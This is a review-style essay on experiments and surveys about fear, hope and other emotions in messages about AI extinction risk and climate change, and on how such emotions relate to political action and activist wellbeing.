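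Some people who call AGI inevitable also benefit from the idea. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to build it. According to the paper, Altman presents AGI as the next in a series of historical ages, and Amodei presents AI as a faster way to get where humanity was already heading. Neither framing leaves much room for deciding not to build it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 at which 21 people testified, most of them from the technology industry. She argues that their accounts of AI helped make alternative ways of governing it look infeasible or even anti-American. A self-interested forecast can still be correct, but senators who hear it mainly from the industry have good reason to seek other views.

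Critics sometimes call a view fatalistic when it isn't. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) calls the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute "explicitly fatalistic", but the institute itself warns of catastrophe unless governments cooperate on drastic action, which gives people something to demand. Even someone who is certain that superhuman AI will come one day can care a great deal about whether it comes in three years or thirty, and who will be able to switch it off. Voters who drop the subject because "it's coming anyway" have usually not considered those questions, and if enough voters drop it, politicians will have one less reason to slow AI development.

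## Experiments with frightening and hopeful messages

Anyone warning people about AI has to decide how much to frighten them. People may ignore a mild warning, but a bleak one may convince them that nothing they do will help. Health campaigners have faced this choice for decades with smoking, cancer and HIV, and most of the theory comes from their work. Researchers have since tested climate messages on tens of thousands of people and begun to test messages about AI.

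### Threat and efficacy in Witte's model

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte set out the extended parallel process model, an influential theory of when fear appeals work. In this model, people who receive a warning first judge how severe the harm would be and how likely they are to suffer it. If the threat seems trivial or unlikely, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

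People who are confident on both counts try to control the danger by following the advice. The others try to control their fear, for example by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that the messenger is manipulating them. More fear should therefore produce more action in the first group and more avoidance in the second.

Suppose Maya's mother receives a leaflet warning that companies may lose control of their AI systems within ten years and that everyone could die. It asks her to write to her senator in support of compulsory safety tests. If she thinks a takeover is science fiction, she throws the leaflet away. If she believes the warning, her reaction depends on whether she thinks she can write the letter and whether she thinks it would help. She can easily write one, so her self-efficacy is high, but she may doubt that the senator will read it, or that tests would catch a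 system clever enough to hide what it is doing. According to Witte, she will then deal with her fear instead of the danger, perhaps by changing the subject whenever Maya mentions AI. A more frightening leaflet would make this worse, but one explaining how voters' letters had helped to pass an earlier safety law might get her to write.

The model suits health advice better than politics. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it regardless of what other people do, while a letter to a senator works only if many other people write too. For climate change and loss of control over AI, response efficacy depends mostly on collective efficacy, which health campaigners can usually ignore.

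### Meta-analyses of fear appeals

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. In each comparison, one group had seen a fear appeal and the other had seen a weaker one or none. The outcome was whether people followed the recommendation or intended to. The usual measure of such effects is Cohen's d:

d = (average with the fear appeal − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation

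The overall effect was 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the fear appeal would have the stronger intention about 59 percent of the time. So fear appeals work on average, but only modestly. Earlier meta-analyses had found overall effects between 0.08 and 0.52.

Bigsby and Albarracín also recorded what each message told people about the recommended response.

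| What the fear appeal told people | Effect (d) |
|---|---|
| The response works | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 0.18 |
| The response may not work | 0.23 |
| They are able to do it | 0.29 |
| Nothing about whether they are able to do it | 0.31 |
| It is difficult to do | 0.09 |

These results support one part of Witte's model. Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they included information that the recommended response works. Reassuring people that they could carry it out made no detectable difference. That conclusion is less secure because it comes from comparing different experiments, and only one experiment in the collection varied the two kinds of information separately.

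The model's prediction of avoidance was less accurate. According to the model, frightening people and then casting doubt on the remedy should backfire, but these messages still had a positive effect of 0.23 (in 17 comparisons). One explanation is that people already have their own beliefs about what works. For example, someone who reads a warning about HIV that doesn't recommend condoms convincingly may already know about them. Few people have comparable experience of what would keep an AI system under control.

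A stricter analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok in 2013 also provides better evidence for Witte's model. They counted only behavior, not intentions, and found no significant overall effect of fear appeals. But strong fear appeals changed behavior more when efficacy was high than when it was low, by 0.31. They had only six comparisons.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, had earlier tested the predictions of many competing theories and found an effect of 0.43 for strong fear appeals that included a statement about efficacy. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on both this analysis and the later one, nonetheless advised against relying on fear alone. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), she recommends training people in the skills they need. She also points out that the experiments compared people by how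 frightening the material they saw was, not by whether they were afraid.

Campaigners on AI have little reason to expect an effect of 0.31, because four-fifths of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analyzed concerned health. The average effect was 0.55 for messages about cancer, but only 0.06 for messages about the environment or society, the category closest to climate change and AI. That category contained just 11 comparisons. The gap may exist because people who check their skin for moles protect themselves, while recycling mostly protects others.

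### A fearful, a hopeful and a mixed article about AI

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* (Johanna Roniger, 2024) describes the most direct test of fear and hope in messages about AI. For her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and could lead to catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

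| Outcome | Effect of the articles | What seemed to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Largest for the fearful article, then the mixed, then the hopeful | Fear, partly offset because readers found the fearful article less credible |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three raised it, with no significant difference between them | Fear, credibility and the belief that regulation would work |
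| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Largest for the fearful article | Fear raised support and hope lowered it |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Small increases for the fearful and hopeful articles | Either emotion |

Participants rated the existential risk from 1 ("extremely low") to 7 ("extremely high"). Among people who had read nothing, 2 percent gave a 7, compared with 9 percent of those who had read the fearful article. If the four groups were equal in size, that is about 6 people compared with 27. Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely to give a 1 as people who had read nothing. Even after reading this article, the most frightening one, 91 percent rated the risk below 7.

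The results on regulation fit the finding that fear appeals work better when people believe in the remedy. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though not significantly so, and its readers were more confident that regulation would be effective. But the fearful article also increased support without offering any reassurance. Under Witte's model, at least some of its readers should have turned away from the subject. Perhaps they did so in ways the survey could not detect, since participants had little opportunity to avoid the subject just after reading about it.

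Hope reduced support for a pause, perhaps because readers who learned that capable people were working on the risks concluded that a pause was unnecessary. Similarly, hope that climate change will solve itself is not associated with political engagement. "Hopeful" is therefore too broad a description of a message, because it covers both messages that build confidence in action and messages that make action seem unnecessary.

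Roniger says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right statistical analyses. She also used only one article for each emotional tone, and a reader pointed out that some other difference between the articles could explain the results. She did not randomly assign the emotions themselves, so people who became frightened may have been more inclined to support regulation before they began reading.

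### Headlines about extinction and concern about present harms

Critics of extinction warnings have argued that they distract people from the harms that AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and the UK. One group saw five headlines about existential risk, with the opening lines of the articles. A second group saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

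Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The effects on concern about present harms were inconsistent. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. In the second, participants rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, the largest, found no such drop, and its participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

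These results are evidence against a simple version of the "finite pool of worry", at least for different harms from the same technology. If frightening people about extinction used up their capacity for concern, their ratings of present harms should have fallen reliably. But participants mostly judged what AI could do and how likely it was, which people can do without worrying. The experiments also lasted only a few minutes, while any competition for attention would happen over weeks.

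Emma Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones. A parliamentary committee with time for only one AI bill may still have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, treats the effect of discussing long-term risks on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

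### Victims, videos and a public lecture

People tend to respond more strongly to one person in need than to many. In an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, the UK and Australia, researchers tested whether this also applies to AI risks. Each participant read a short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed a single victim, and the others used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Every story increased concern, but stories about individual victims increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

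Extinction is a hard subject for this technique because it has no victims yet. However, the researchers invented the most compelling story in the experiment, which was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. The other stories drew on news reports. Evidently a victim doesn't have to be real for readers to become concerned, which raises a question of honesty for campaigners. One commenter objected that vividness is a poor goal unless people also come away with an accurate understanding of the danger.

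The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 study in which 500 American and Dutch people read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

A more recent study surveyed the audience at a lecture that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers the 89 of about 180 attendees whose answers from before and after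 the event could be matched.

Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, although 61 percent of people did not change their answer. Another 29 people raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and nobody in that group lowered it. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Nearly everyone already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent.

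Neither study had a control group, so people may have changed their answers partly to give the organizers what they seemed to want. At Harvard, people answered the same questions an hour apart, the second time just after the speaker had made his case, though anonymously. They had also chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and their first estimates were about ten times the median of 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Both studies come from people with an interest in the result, since the Existential Risk Observatory exists to raise awareness and Soares was assessing his own lecture. The pattern among newcomers and experts is still informative, because a wish to please the speaker should have affected both groups, but with only ten experts it could easily be a coincidence.

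An event like this might frighten people, encourage them or do both, but Kestin and Soares did not ask about either effect. Their survey shows that people can leave with higher estimates of the danger, but it did not measure whether they slept worse or wrote to anyone about it.

### The case against extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings about extinction fail to mobilize the public, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of death. People also underestimate exponential growth, so the idea of AI systems improving themselves faster and faster feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage more with information that relates to their own lives, which a takeover by superintelligent machines does not.

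To test their advice, they surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

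Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups. The paper's summary ranks it last in every demographic group, but the results place it fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Older people responded most to the messages about jobs and children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants.

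This is good evidence that Americans in 2025 found jobs a more persuasive reason to act than extinction. But the method, called maximum difference scaling, only ranks messages against one another. People choose a best and a worst message in each question, so one theme would come last even if every message were persuasive. Without a group that read no message, the test cannot show that extinction warnings have no effect, and Roniger's experiment suggests that they do have one.

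Participants also had to predict what would move them, and people are not always good at that. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A worker might therefore choose the message about jobs as the most compelling but respond by taking a course rather than signing a petition.

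The test also used only three messages per theme. Mental health had a low average largely because of one message, in which a chatbot had been a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality. Without that message, the theme scored about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the style, but in a test this small, one message that happens to do badly can pull down a theme's average. The story about a victim of a nerve agent shows how effective a message about an extreme risk can be when it uses a well-told example.

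#### Terror management theory

The argument about death rests on terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. They proposed that people protect themselves from the thought of death by holding on to their culture's beliefs and to a sense of their own worth. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. If the theory is right, those who wrote about death should later defend their country or values more strongly against criticism.

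Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this effect. In Many Labs 4, psychologists at more than a dozen laboratories repeated a well-known 1994 experiment with over 1,500 participants. They could not reproduce the original result, even in laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory have disputed the analysis. One failed replication does not refute hundreds of studies, but it does make the theory a weak basis for telling campaigners what to avoid.

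The theory might not apply to AI even if the laboratory effect were solid. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are inferring its application from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence. People who cling to their values after thinking about death may value activism, and the reminder should then make them campaign harder. The team's own results also fit the theory poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about rogue AI, although such weapons threaten people with death at least as plainly. When the subject was children, focus groups were moved most by the suicides of teenagers who had been using chatbots.

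A simpler explanation for extinction's low ranking is that many people think it unlikely, and a warning they don't believe gives them no reason to act. Roniger's readers likewise found the fearful article less credible. In Witte's terms, such people dismiss the threat before they consider what to do about it. If this is right, the ranking could change as opinions do. The October 2025 test came before more than a year of further progress in AI and Paul Christiano's public warning of a takeover.

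#### *The Day After*

*The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war, is the obvious counterexample to the case against extinction messages. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves list it among the films that succeeded in mobilizing the public. They reply in a footnote that nuclear war was not abstract for its audience, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and many millions still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

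That reply reasonably defends their third point, that people need something in their own experience to hold on to. But it undermines their first, that reminders of mortality make people turn away. If that were so, a film about mass death should have made viewers turn away, and their familiarity with bombed cities would only have made the reminder stronger. So the film suggests that the difficulty lies in making extinction through AI believable and concrete, not in the fact that it involves dying. Writers and filmmakers may be able to make it believable and concrete.

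#### The authors' interest

Two of the paper's authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which might run the kind of campaign the paper recommends. However, the authors worry about extinction themselves and say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to come last.

Trippenbach and colleagues also hope that a campaign about everyday harms will help prevent catastrophes. Public anger over suicides linked to chatbots, for instance, could lead to laws requiring safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would apply to more dangerous systems. This is plausible for safety tests if the law is broad enough. But politicians might settle for an age limit on chatbots, as Trippenbach and colleagues concede, and that would do nothing to prevent people from losing control of AI.

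### Seventeen climate messages in the United States

Climate researchers have gone further by testing many messages at once and recording some of what people did. For *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues asked experts to submit messages designed to encourage climate advocacy. They tested 17 of these messages on 31,324 Americans selected to resemble the population in age, race, gender and ethnicity. A control group saw no message.

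Afterwards, participants could join climate groups' mailing lists, share a video, sign a petition, donate money or write a letter to their representative. The researchers delivered the letters. They also asked participants to commit to actions the team could not check, such as attending a march, and combined the answers into scales for public, political and financial advocacy.

The most consistently effective message stressed collective efficacy and the emotional benefits of taking part. It described how the Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists, had helped advance climate policy, and said that acting with others would make readers happier. On scales from 0 to 100, it raised public advocacy by 10 points and political advocacy by 6. A message about keeping America's natural monuments pure and sacred raised both by about as much, and raised financial advocacy by 6 points. This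 second message also affected Republicans' financial advocacy, while most of the other messages had little effect on Republicans.

A different message, which presented protecting the environment as patriotic, increased letter writing the most. It raised the odds of writing a letter by 27 percent, which corresponds to an increase from 41 percent of people in the control group to about 47 percent. That is a substantial effect for a few minutes of reading. Some participants wrote against climate action, but the effect was nearly the same when the researchers counted only people who wrote in favor of it.

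*Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* examines the same participants' feelings and finds that advocacy rose most after messages that stirred both negative emotions, such as anger and guilt, and positive ones, such as hope and pride. People who felt more anger, guilt, sadness, anxiety or hope also took more action. An earlier version, *Climate Communications Evoking both Negative and Positive Emotions Drive Advocacy*, adds that the most effective messages evoked similar mixes of emotions, even though they were based on very different theories.

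The messages also differed in length, subject and what they told people about their chances of success, so the result does not prove that the mixture of feelings caused the action. A follow-up experiment with 1,986 people separated the emotional content from the information about efficacy, and the two together worked best. Goldwert and colleagues attribute the success of their leading message mainly to efficacy beliefs, but say the emotional part was also crucial. This is close to Witte's view that people need both a reason to care and a response that works, although here the response is collective and the feelings include hope.

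The researchers contacted participants again after two weeks, but only a quarter replied, too few to tell how long the effects last.

### A frightening message in 63 countries

A larger trial had less encouraging results for frightening messages. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One message aimed to produce negative emotions by describing the consequences of climate change. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information online. Finally, participants could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-searching task, and the researchers paid for a tree for each page completed.

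The frightening message increased information sharing by 12.1 percentage points, the most of the 11 messages. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. The message also reduced support for climate policies among people with low or moderate belief in climate change. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, but only by 2.6 points out of 100.

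The tree-planting result is weaker evidence against fear appeals than it looks, because the four messages that reduced planting also took the longest, and participants may have had less time or patience left for a dull task. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification*, a later study of how much effort people will make for the climate, found some support for the same "doom and gloom" approach. Fatigue less easily explains the loss of policy support among doubters, who may have thought the message was exaggerated. AI campaigners should consider that possibility when addressing people who regard extinction as science fiction.

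*Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries* looks more closely at 5,167 participants who received the frightening message. Their anger, anxiety, depression, fear and guilt increased, and their hope fell. Those with more of these negative emotions believed more firmly in climate change, supported more policies, were more willing to share information and did more of the online task. The people who did less were mainly those who felt indifferent rather than helpless.

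Readers of the frightening message planted fewer trees than people who had not read it, but among those readers, the frightened ones planted more than the others. People who care about the climate are probably both more easily upset by bad news and more willing to work to get trees planted, whatever they have just read. The finding on helplessness is therefore only moderate evidence against the idea that despair makes people give up. It does suggest that indifference is at least as big a problem for campaigners as despair.

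In two smaller experiments, with 413 and 440 people, researchers tried to change how participants imagined the future. Thinking about a society that had adapted successfully to climate change made people more hopeful, and hope went with stronger intentions to take collective action. In the second experiment, imagining a grim future made people more afraid, and fear also went with stronger intentions to act.

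### Agreement between the fields, and the gap in the AI evidence

Frightening messages about AI and climate change make people take the threat more seriously, and most readers do not shut down in response. Believing that a solution would work also helps in both fields. The evidence for this is stronger for climate, where researchers experimentally varied how effective a solution seemed, than for AI, where Roniger observed that people who trusted regulation were more likely to support it.

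It is less clear that the advice to combine fear with hope applies to AI. In Roniger's experiment, the mixed article was no better than the other two at raising support for regulation, and it raised perceived risk less than the fearful one. This may be because her hopeful passages described efforts to reduce the risks, while the successful climate message told readers what people like them had achieved together. To copy that message, AI campaigners would need comparable successes to describe. Opponents of data centers have some, but presenting a canceled data center as proof that the public can stop superintelligence would be misleading.

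The AI and climate studies differ most in what researchers measured. Most of the AI studies recorded opinions or intentions within minutes of the message.

| AI study | Participants | Compared with | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roniger | 1,200 | People who read no article | Perceived risk, support for policies, intentions |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | People who saw no headlines | Beliefs about risks |
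| Stories with and without a victim | 1,794 | The same risk told with statistics | Concern |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Other messages | Which message people thought would make them act |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 | The same people beforehand | Estimated chance of extinction |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | The same people beforehand | Estimated risk, confidence, priority |

Hoes and Gilardi invited some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on beliefs. None of these studies counted letters or donations, whereas the American climate researchers did.

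The climate results show that stated intentions can be misleading. Among Americans who had seen no message, 65 percent committed to attending a climate march, but only 22 percent signed up for a climate organization's newsletter and 16 percent shared a video. Marching takes an afternoon, far longer than subscribing to a newsletter, so many people probably didn't keep that commitment. Roniger's participants said how likely they were to read or talk about AI risks in the next six months, and nobody checked whether they did.

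## From feeling to political action: surveys and observed behaviour

Experiments with messages record what people do in the minutes after reading something. They can't show whether people who have been anxious for years are more likely to join a protest group, or how they feel after a year in one. Climate researchers have studied these questions using surveys, interviews with activists and social media posts. Few such studies exist of AI campaigners, although people have marched, fasted, canceled subscriptions and voted over AI.

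### Anxious people and angry people

The broadest summary of the climate research is the 2025 meta-analysis by Clara Kühner and her colleagues. It covered 94 studies with 170,747 adults in 27 countries, according to *Study* (Sika, 2025), a press release from Leipzig University. People with more climate anxiety tended to have lower wellbeing. They also tended to do more for the environment, alone and with others, and to support climate policies more. These links remained when the team took generalized anxiety into account, so they were not just a by-product of a generally anxious temperament. Their strength varied with the questionnaire used.

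Kühner told Dunne that people need more opportunities to channel their anxiety into climate action. That advice may be sound, but it goes beyond her evidence, because the meta-analysis included only correlational studies.

Strong anxiety may not be necessary for action. In a British study, *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, people who were merely concerned about climate change were also more likely to take part in activism, and anxiety explained only part of the link between concern and activism. Younger people were more anxious than older people, but the associations of concern and anxiety with action were similar in strength at every age.

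Anger may matter more than anxiety for activism. Thea Gregersen, Gisle Andersen and Endre Tvinnereim surveyed 2,046 people in Norway about their climate emotions for *The strength and content of climate anger* (2023). They report that anger was the strongest predictor of self-reported activism after they accounted for other emotions and people's backgrounds. Angrier people also supported climate policy more strongly, but they made no greater effort to cut their own emissions.

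Fear and guilt best predicted support for policy, while sadness and hope were more closely linked to changes in personal habits, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Anger, a powerful driver of climate-change activism* (2023). Hope may therefore help someone keep cycling to work without making her more likely to join a march.

In *How does climate-related anger influence public engagement?* (Lubag, 2024), the Norwegians also explained in their own words what made them angry. They most often cited the human actions that cause climate change, and many named politicians. Anger at human actions, or at human qualities such as greed, was associated with more engagement of every kind. Blaming a particular culprit made no difference. Anger at people who deny climate change or put money first was associated with activism but not with the other outcomes.

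About a tenth of the answers came from people who were angry for the opposite reason. They thought that others exaggerated the threat, or they resented measures against it, and they were less engaged on every count. A pollster who only counted angry people would have grouped them with the activists. Similarly, of the 30 percent of Americans who told Rutgers researchers in 2026 that they were angry about AI, some may be angry at AI companies and others at people who want to restrict those companies.

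### Which comes first

A single survey that finds someone both anxious and politically active can't show whether the anxiety led to the activism. Suppose Jonas, the hypothetical student who worries about climate collapse, joins a protest group because he is frightened. A survey a year later would record an anxious activist. It would record the same thing if he had joined because a friend invited him and then become frightened while listening to talks about crop failure, or if neither had caused the other and growing up in a family that cared about nature had made him both anxious and active.

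Gregersen and her colleagues acknowledge, in a passage quoted by Free Malaysia Today, that anger may lead some people into activism, while others may join for companionship and grow angrier after learning more about climate change from fellow protesters.

The review *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults* describes a Turkish survey of 103 young climate activists and 203 other young people. The activists averaged 4.38 on a climate anxiety scale from 1 to 5, and the others averaged 3.34. The gap is large, but it doesn't show who was anxious before they became activists. The figures also contain an error, because the activists' reported standard deviation is 1.60, and the highest possible value with an average of 4.38 on this scale is about 1.45.

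Researchers can get closer to an answer by surveying the same people more than once. In Germany, 1,355 people reported their climate anxiety and environmental behavior twice, six months apart. *Reciprocal relations between climate change anxiety and pro-environmental behavior* found that each weakly predicted an increase in the other, even among people with similar values, which suggests that the two slightly reinforce each other.

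*Do climate anxiety and pro-environmental behaviour affect one another?* (McLean, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Massey University, found no such effect in Australia and New Zealand. In the study, 700 adults answered the same questions in five successive months. McLean used a model that sets aside lasting differences between people, such as one person always being more anxious and recycling more than another. McLean then tested whether people did more for the environment than usual after a month in which they were more anxious than usual. They did not, and doing more did not make them less anxious a month later.

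The two results may be compatible. In a study with only two rounds, a lasting difference between people can look like an effect of anxiety, and controlling for values removes only some such differences. On the other hand, McLean's participants scored very low on an anxiety scale that measures impairment, so there was little variation from which to detect an effect. Neither study was mainly about protest. Someone whose anxiety rises one month can recycle more the next, but is unlikely to have joined a movement by then.

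### A year in the lives of young activists

In *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action* (2026), Rhiannon Thompson of Imperial College London, with Curtin and other colleagues, surveyed 151 environmental activists and volunteers in the UK, aged 16 to 35, and 90 other people of the same ages. They repeated the survey after six and twelve months.

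The table shows by how many points the activists and volunteers differed from the others on each scale. The later columns compare people who started with the same score. Differences in parentheses are small enough to be due to chance.

| Measure | At the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | +1.9 | +5.6 | +2.2 |
| Symptoms of depression and anxiety | (+0.9) | −3.7 | (−1.1) |
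| Distress about climate change | (+1.6) | +5.4 | (−4.2) |
| Impairment from climate change distress | +2.7 | (−0.7) | −5.5 |
| Hope about climate change | (+1.8) | +11.1 | (+1.9) |
| Social connectedness | (+1.6) | +6.4 | (−0.2) |

At six months, the activists and volunteers were more distressed about the climate than comparable people, but they were also happier, more hopeful and less depressed. Judged by climate distress alone, activism would have appeared harmful. By the end of the year, climate change was interfering less with their daily lives than with other people's, and their wellbeing was still slightly higher, but they no longer had an advantage in hope or connectedness.

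This is the best evidence so far that action can raise distress about a threat, at least for a time, while improving the rest of a person's life. But nobody was randomly assigned to activism, and the two groups differed at the start. Eighty-one percent of the activists and volunteers were white, compared with 44 percent of the others. The gain in wellbeing at six months is also suspiciously large for a scale that runs only from 7 to 35. These people already called themselves activists or volunteers when the study began, so they had presumably received some of the benefit by then.

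Dropout is another problem. Of the 241 people who began, 127 answered the last survey. Thompson and her colleagues gave extra weight to participants who resembled those who left, but could match them only on characteristics recorded at the start. If activists who burned out also stopped answering surveys, the final results would look too good.

Among otherwise similar participants, those with more hope or more connectedness at six months had more climate distress at twelve months. This doesn't fit well with the common belief that activism relieves distress by providing hope and company. However, connectedness did seem to account for about an eighth of the improvement in wellbeing.

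The team also held discussion groups and collected journals from 24 young people, some of whom had not taken part in the surveys. Both activists and non-activists described fear, guilt, sadness and anger. Only non-activists described feeling powerless, and some said they had stopped thinking about the subject. Activists also saw governments and companies as obstacles, but treated them as something to fight. "When I'm angry I will fight back," one said. Activism may have given them a sense of power, or people who feel powerless may not become activists. Other non-activists stayed away because they lacked time or money, knew of no group nearby, or didn't know anyone who belonged to one.

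### Protesting without expecting to win

Extinction Rebellion (XR), a movement founded in Britain in 2018, uses nonviolent lawbreaking, such as blocking roads, to press governments to act on climate change. For *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions* (2026), Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues invited all 160,103 subscribers to XR's British mailing list to take a survey in the winter of 2024–25. They analyzed 1,375 responses, less than 1% of the number invited. The respondents were noticeably older than the crowds at XR's protests, with a median age of 63, and 13% had been arrested for their activism.

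The researchers asked how willing people were to take part in rule-abiding action, such as petitions and authorized marches, and rule-breaking action, such as roadblocks and occupations. They also separated three beliefs that other studies often combine under "efficacy". The table gives standardized coefficients for each kind of action, and parentheses again mark results that could be due to chance.

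| Belief, experience or feeling | Rule-abiding action | Rule-breaking action |
|---|---|---|
| The movement can achieve its political aims | (0.05) | (0.03) |
| Protest strengthens the movement | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| My own participation matters | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Having been watched, arrested, fined or jailed | (−0.05) | 0.30 |
| Anger at repression | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Contempt over repression | (0.01) | 0.12 |
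| Fear of repression | (0.01) | −0.10 |

Believing that the movement could win made no detectable difference to either kind of action. This seems to conflict with the American message experiments, in which a story of collective success was among the most effective messages. But those messages were meant to win over ordinary citizens, while most people on XR's list had belonged to it for years. Subscribers who needed to expect victory may have left long before. Those who stayed seemed to care more about whether protest strengthened the movement and whether their own part in it counted.

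In the survey, respondents who were more doubtful about winning were no more willing to block a road. This does not support the proposal by some researchers that activists break rules when they despair of changing anything by ordinary means, because they feel they have nothing to lose.

The emotions in this survey were reactions to how the authorities treat protesters, not to climate change, so the results can't be compared with the Norwegian ones. Someone can be terrified of climate change without fearing the police. The strong link between past punishment and rule-breaking has at least two explanations. Arrest may harden people and reduce their fear, as Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues suggest, but people who are willing to sit in the road are also the ones who get arrested. Anyone whom an arrest had frightened away from activism altogether had probably unsubscribed, so the survey would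 have missed them.

### How members handle fear and despair

XR treats its members' feelings as part of its work. It calls this "regenerative culture" and practises it through check-ins at meetings, grief circles, debriefings after protests and workshops on burnout.

*Climate Activism and Coping With Eco-Emotions* (Eklöf, Vestergren and Klöckner, 2026) draws on 2022 interviews with 13 current and 13 former Extinction Rebellion activists in Sweden. Several said it was a relief to be among people who shared their alarm, and one said this kept them from feeling "crazy". Another had joined out of anxiety, which then faded. Some who left found they could no longer face the subject at all. "Now it's more like I've cut off how I feel," one of them said.

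The arrangement didn't suit everybody. One former member complained of meetings where people might spend a quarter of an hour on their feelings. Another had come to work out how social movements could save the planet and had little interest in group therapy. Some people left because of quarrels or the pandemic, when meetings stopped or moved online and the effort began to seem pointless to some. Others wore themselves out despite constant reminders to rest, because they felt too guilty or responsible to stop.

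Many of the 30 activists whom Giæver and Russell (2024) interviewed in *‘Courage without the certainty of a happy ending’* coped by no longer expecting to succeed. Twenty-three of the 30 belonged to XR. One activist found it "tremendously liberating" to accept that the environment might collapse, and described this as acceptance without apathy. Members who had set out to save the world, by contrast, often ended up exhausted. Giæver and Russell also heard of a "depressed servitude" in parts of the movement, in which people carried on while assuming that everyone would soon be dead. Some members coped by meditating or running, others by drinking too much or taking drugs.

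Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar when he told people working on AI risk to aim for dignity instead of survival. The activists' accounts suggest that some people can work this way for years. They also suggest why Ladish found Yudkowsky's wording depressing, since acceptance may be close to depressed servitude.

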